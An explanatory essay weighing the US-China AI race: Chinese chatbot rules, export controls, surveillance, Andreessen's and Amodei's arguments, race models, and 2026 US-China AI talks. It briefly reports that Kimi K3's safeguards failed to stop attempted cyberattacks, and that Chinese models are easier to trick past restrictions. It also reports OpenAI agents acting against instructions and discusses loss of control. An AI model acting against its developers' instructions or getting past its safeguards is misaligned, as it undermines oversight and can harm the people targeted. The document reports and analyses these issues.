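China regulated chatbots before the United States did, though people who make the China argument often assume that rules would hold back only the West. Chinese rules that took effect in January 2023 require companies to "dispel rumors" spread with content their products generate. Broader measures on generative AI followed that August. A company that offers the public a service that could influence opinion must pass a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities, who can order it to suspend the service. The measures exempt research and products that companies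 do not offer to the public in China.

An earlier draft of China's AI rules would have held developers responsible for the truth and accuracy of their training data. Ding predicted that officials would soften this requirement, and the final version requires developers only to take effective steps to improve the data. He expected political censorship to be the lasting burden. Training cannot guarantee that a chatbot will never discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, so a Chinese company also has to filter the model's answers, a step OpenAI does not need. Ding thought this would push companies towards business software, where politics rarely comes up.

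The cost of complying with China's AI rules is hard to estimate. American Affairs reports that developers must register proprietary data and in some cases set up ethics committees, and that national technical standards may mean months of paperwork for smaller companies. But many Chinese local governments also give developers vouchers that typically cover 30 to 60 per cent of the cost of renting compute, so a company may receive more in subsidies than it spends on compliance.

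Chinese developers narrowed the gap from years to months while these rules were in force. That is evidence against the idea that any binding rule makes a country lose the race, though they might have progressed faster without the rules.

But the Chinese rules mostly protect the government from unwelcome speech and do much less about the severe harms that American safety rules address. When UK AISI and CAISI asked Kimi K3 to carry out cyberattacks, its safeguards did not stop it from trying. Chan told Congress that Chinese models are also easier than American ones to trick into ignoring their restrictions. A strict American safety rule could therefore place a burden on American companies that Chinese companies don't face, even though Chinese companies face plenty of other regulation.

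### What else changes the lead?

Export controls have probably done more to preserve the American lead than safety rules have done to reduce it. Chan said the controls had slowed China by making large amounts of compute harder to get. Chinese companies still stayed close through efficient engineering, smuggled chips, rented foreign data centres and distillation. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in computing power equal to about 660,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's total. The estimate is very uncertain, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

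The controls also gave China a reason to make its own chips. Domestic products made up nearly 41 per cent of the Chinese market for AI chips in 2025, whereas Nvidia had held at least 90 per cent before 2023. Chan therefore thinks the controls may speed up Chinese chipmaking in the long run. An analysis from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) is more favourable to the controls. Even with generous assumptions about Huawei's factories, it projects that the total computing power of Huawei's output will fall from 5 per cent of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2 per cent in 2027, because Nvidia is improving faster.

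Until recently, Chinese companies could avoid the controls by renting Nvidia chips in other countries. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Companies that lose this access will have to rely more on Chinese chips, which Chan describes as weaker and harder to get. Later that month, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that chip controls and a crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind.

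Parrack notes that China could close much or all of the American lead overnight by stealing a model's parameters or the methods behind it, and that laboratories are not on course to keep out a determined state. Safety rules that require better security would therefore help protect the lead, and Parrack argues that a slower pace would give companies time to improve their security. Anthropic also lists tighter chip controls and action against distillation among the steps that could secure a commanding lead by 2028. It has a commercial interest in both, since they would hold back its Chinese competitors.

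Andreessen's business partner Ben Horowitz argues nearly the opposite. In *Ben Horowitz* (2026), a16z's summary of a podcast episode, he blames the Biden administration for treating AI like the Manhattan Project and keeping American models closed. He thinks it was always a delusion that American laboratories could keep secrets when they employ so many Chinese nationals. In his account, secrecy held back American developers while DeepSeek and other Chinese companies supplied the open-weight models that everyone else built on. He thinks these models also give China cultural influence, because the values in their parameters affect how they discuss Tiananmen Square or free speech.

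Horowitz is right that China has gained ground in open-weight models. On Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads, and Chan notes that Airbnb's customer service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. Bresnick (2026) points out in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that American infrastructure helps Chinese models spread. Slowing the development of new Chinese models does not stop people from using the ones already released.

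But government policy probably did not keep American models closed. Meta's open-weight Llama models were once the industry standard, and no federal law stopped other companies from publishing theirs. Chan attributes the shortage of open-weight American models mainly to business incentives, since companies earn more by charging for access. He suggests that the government could pay for open-weight development.

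Safety rules could still make the shortage worse if they held developers responsible for every later use of a model. A company that sells access can cut off a dangerous customer, but it cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded. The testing and disclosure rules whose cost Alexander estimated do not require such recalls.

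## Is Chinese dominance the greatest risk from AI?

Some of what Andreessen feared from Chinese AI has already happened. In Xinjiang, the western region where China has detained very large numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims, police use a system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform to pick out people to investigate. For *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered the mobile app that connects officers to the system and found that it flagged people for such things as using too much electricity or avoiding the front door. That year *The New York Times* reported that police in the central city of Sanmenxia had run 500,000 checks in a month on whether residents were Uyghurs.

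AI surveillance seems to help the Chinese government suppress protest. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economists Beraja, Kao, Yang and colleagues found that Chinese local governments bought more facial-recognition AI after political unrest, and that these purchases reduced later protest. The companies that won the contracts then developed more new software, including for commercial customers. Repression may therefore help China's AI industry grow.

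China also exports these tools, as Andreessen said it would. In a 2019 index for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, Steven Feldstein counted 63 countries that used AI surveillance technology from Chinese companies, 36 of which had joined the Belt and Road programme. American companies supplied 32 countries. In a second 2023 paper, Beraja and colleagues found that autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to buy Chinese surveillance AI, above all in years of unrest, but found no such pattern in purchases of American AI. But Feldstein found that about half of advanced democracies used AI surveillance too.

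The Chinese military is also buying AI. In 2021 researchers at CSET studied 343 of its AI contracts and found purchases for autonomous vehicles, intelligence analysis, electronic warfare and target recognition.

The best reason to rank Chinese dominance above other risks is that it might be permanent. Dictators need many people to watch, censor, arrest and sometimes shoot their opponents, and some of those people may refuse. AI could do much of that work. Voters in a democracy can remove a government that misuses AI, but people under a dictatorship that relied on AI might never get the chance. If the dictatorship also had overwhelming military power, no other country could force it to change.

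Andreessen went too far, though, when he wrote that the Party sees AI as a means of population control, "full stop". Control is clearly one aim of the Chinese government's 2017 AI plan, which he linked to. Officials wanted to track "group cognition and psychological changes" and expected AI to play an irreplaceable role in maintaining social stability. But they also wanted a stronger military and a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan (then about $150 billion) by 2030, and they planned to use AI in factories, farms, hospitals, schools and care for the elderly.

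### What would dominance require?

China did all this while it was behind the United States in AI. Police don't need a frontier model to recognise faces. The evidence of abuse is strong, but it doesn't show that an American lead prevents abuse. Dominance would be a greater danger than what China already does only if it let China coerce countries that can now resist.

In *The Race to What?* (2026), Stefan Bauschard, who writes a newsletter on AI and education, argues that a higher benchmark score matters only if it changes what one country can do to another. China would have a serious advantage, for example, if it could break into American weapons systems and the United States could neither detect the attacks nor recover from them. AI-driven drones also need minerals, factories, energy and trained soldiers, so the country with the best model would not necessarily have the best air force. But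 Chinese companies already make most of the world's small commercial drones, so China might need only a slight lead in models to gain a large military advantage.

Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official under President Biden, also doubts that one country will win outright. In *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), he divides the competition into several areas, including frontier models, computing infrastructure, global standards, and the use of AI in robots, factories and weapons. A lead in one does not guarantee a lead in another. The United States has far more compute, but China could do better at spreading cheaper models abroad and putting AI into machines. Kahl thinks the most plausible result is "an asymmetric form of AI bipolarity", in which each country leads in some areas. He wants the United States to prepare for a long competition while working with China on shared risks.

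Scott Alexander had questioned the idea of an AI race three years earlier, in *Most Technologies Aren't Races* (2023). He asked who had won the races for electricity, cars and computers. Some inventors and companies grew rich, but the balance of power hardly changed and every developed country ended up with the technology. He considered nuclear weapons different because a country either has them or doesn't. He compared AI to the stealth bomber because a country two years behind has slightly worse AI, just as America's rivals had slightly worse planes.

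Britain's early industrialisation is a stronger counterexample than any of his. Steam-powered gunboats helped Britain defeat China in the First Opium War of 1839–42, and China suffered for decades before industrial technology spread. The example shows that a general-purpose technology can change the balance of power, but not that a short lead is enough, because Britain's lead was far longer than the six to nine months that most estimates now give the United States.

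Alexander made an exception for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. If an AI could improve itself, and each improvement made the next one easier, a few months' lead could become a lead of centuries overnight, and there really would be a race. But developers would have no time to test each version before a much stronger one replaced it, and Alexander thought people would probably lose control. Everyone he knew who believed in such a rapid takeoff also expected disaster.

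He therefore accused people who make the China argument of inconsistency. If AI is an ordinary technology, a short delay for safety does little harm, because a country that falls behind can catch up. If AI is powerful enough to let the first country that builds it rule the world, then whether anyone can control it matters more than who builds it.

This dilemma leaves out a middle case, in which AI could improve fast enough for a six-month lead to matter in a war but slowly enough for developers to test and correct each version. In 2023, Alexander doubted a rapid takeoff, partly because compute was often the limiting resource. Three years later, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models were writing most of the code at major AI companies, so AI is already speeding up part of its own development. Andreessen's ranking is most plausible in the middle case, but even there it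 holds only if developers can keep control without slowing down much, and he gave no evidence that they can.

Alexander also argued that once someone built a superintelligence that obeyed its makers, it would matter little whether Xi Jinping or an American was in charge. He reasoned that Xi put Uyghurs in camps out of fear of revolt, and that a ruler whom nobody could overthrow would have no such fear. This is the weakest part of his essay, because the Chinese government has also tried to change the Uyghurs' religion and culture, and absolute power would not remove that motive.

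### How much depends on misalignment?

Andreessen dismissed misalignment as a "category error," arguing that AI is no more alive than a toaster. But a machine can pursue a goal without being alive. A chess program plays to win, and training can give an AI agent a goal its developers did not intend.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made a related point in a 2023 reply to the essay. Andreessen had argued that people would build and control AI, and Patel answered that the scientists who built the Chernobyl nuclear plant did not want it to melt down. He agreed that it would be very bad if China took the lead, but he thought much of the harm would come from Chinese developers neglecting alignment. On this view, American companies would create the same danger if they neglected alignment in order to win.

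The Chinese Communist Party has its own reasons to want AI it can control. Hyams notes that Chen Yixin, who heads China's Ministry of State Security, argued in September 2026 that AI threatens Party rule and called for more control. But making a chatbot avoid forbidden subjects is much easier than making a highly capable agent reliably obedient, so successful censorship is little evidence that the Party could control such an agent.

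OpenAI's 2026 reports of its own agents acting against instructions show that a company can build and run a model without fully controlling it. They don't show that AI will permanently escape human control or try to kill people. Andreessen calls the fear that AI will decide to kill humanity a category error because AI is not alive. The reports are evidence against that argument, since the agents didn't need to be alive to act in ways their developers hadn't intended.

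Andreessen's ranking depends on treating the risk of losing control of AI as close to zero. Suppose slowing down raised the chance of Chinese dominance by five percentage points and lowered the chance of losing control by two. Racing would then be better only if Chinese dominance were more than 40 per cent as bad as losing control. If slowing down did nothing to prevent a loss of control, racing would be better however small the harm from Chinese dominance. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody knows the real ones. But Andreessen reached his conclusion by assuming that slowing down wouldn't lower the chance of losing control, so any evidence that misalignment is real and that more time would help prevent it weakens the case for racing.

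### Amodei's alternative

Dario Amodei shares Andreessen's fear of a Chinese lead but wants AI development to slow down. In an essay that SiliconANGLE (2026) covered in January, he wrote that China was several years behind in producing advanced chips in quantity, and that there was "no reason to give a giant boost" to its AI industry during that time. In September, he argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies in democracies could slow down, but only by as much as their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party. Export controls fit this plan because a longer lead leaves more time for safety work.

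Amodei gave two reasons to fear a Chinese lead. He expected Chinese projects to take alignment risks that American companies were working to prevent. Even if those projects avoided disaster, he wrote, they would be able to "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones.

China's commerce ministry called Amodei's September essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI", according to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, quoted researchers who said Amodei wanted cooperation and containment at once. One of them, Xiang Ligang, noted that Amodei accepted that a slowdown would eventually need China's cooperation, but proposed cutting off its chips and openly sought a wider American lead. The criticism is partly propaganda, but Xiang identified a real difficulty,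 because the steps that would give America time to slow down also give China less reason to join.

Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but calls the danger Amodei describes "more asserted than demonstrated". Amodei doesn't explain how a better model would let China defeat countries with large armies, strong allies and, in some cases, nuclear weapons. Andreessen's essay doesn't explain this either.

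Bauschard also accuses Amodei of contradicting himself by warning that AI may escape human control and then assuming that it will obey the Chinese state. This is unfair, because Amodei considered both possibilities. He could fear that Chinese AI might go out of control, and also that it might obey its makers and give them military power, without assuming that both would happen.

### Could racing make things worse?

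*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) presents a simple mathematical model of an AI race. Each team chooses how careful to be, and care makes disaster less likely but slows the team down. A team scores 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e is enmity, or how much the team minds losing to that rival. A team has no reason to take risks when e is 0. Its reason to take them is strongest when e is 1, because a rival's safe victory is then as bad for the team as a disaster.

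Andreessen's ranking implies enmity at or near its maximum, so a laboratory that believed him would take more risks than one that did not. But a team that is far enough ahead can still be careful without losing the race, which supports Amodei's wish to protect the American lead. The model leaves out governments, which could require every team in a country to take the same precautions.

A race could also lead to war. Bauschard cites a March 2025 report in which FP Analytics warned that China might act against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects if it thought American companies were close to AGI. China would have the most reason to act before the American advantage became lasting. Weakness can invite attack too, and Bauschard accepts that democracies need enough military and technological strength to deter one. Both dangers are speculative, but a larger American lead would not necessarily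 make the United States safer.

Hyams uses the Cold War as a model for restraint. When the Soviet Union got the bomb in 1949, he writes, the United States led an international effort to control nuclear technology, rather than publishing it or removing all regulation so that private companies could build weapons faster. He doesn't mention that both countries later built tens of thousands of warheads. They also signed a partial ban on nuclear tests in 1963, so rivals can compete and agree on limits at the same time.

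### What have Trump and Xi agreed?

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start new talks on AI safety. On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in New York that the two countries alert each other to serious AI incidents. The proposal left out chip export controls, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026).

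Xi visited Washington later that week, and the two governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their statements, which are almost identical except for the name of the technology. The White House wrote "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and said the two sides had agreed to use it, but the Chinese government wrote "AI".

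Neither announcement limited what either country could build. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the dialogue to include an exchange of best practices for testing advanced models before release. Such an exchange would bring the dialogue closer to safety rules, but it would not oblige either country to use the methods they shared.

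The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Trump opposed global rules that he said could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety. The next day, Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. In 2024, Xi and President Biden had made a narrower agreement that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons.

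The scope of the new pledge is unclear. Bessent first spoke of "any military decisions" and then of "major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He also said the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American laboratories to stay ahead. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that disputes over AI chips remained unresolved. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in December.

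The agreements still lack detail. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report. In mid-November the governments had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). A government might also hesitate to report an accident that would reveal a secret project or a weakness in its defences.

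Stricter limits would be much harder to verify. Satellites can photograph a missile silo but cannot show what a company is training inside a data centre. Inspectors could count and locate chips, but they would also need to know what the chips were doing. Both countries would also worry that inspections were a cover for espionage. The military pledge has a similar problem, because a drone that waits for human approval can look exactly like one that does not. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, describe mistrust, rivalry and American accusations of AI theft as obstacles to cooperation.

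Some former US officials think talks are worthwhile even without trust, because the discussions would give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). Agreeing to share warnings is also easier than agreeing to limits, since a country can benefit from hearing about a dangerous model even if it doubts everything else the other side says. But a joint slowdown would require each government to believe that the other was not secretly continuing, and nothing the two leaders have announced would let either government check.
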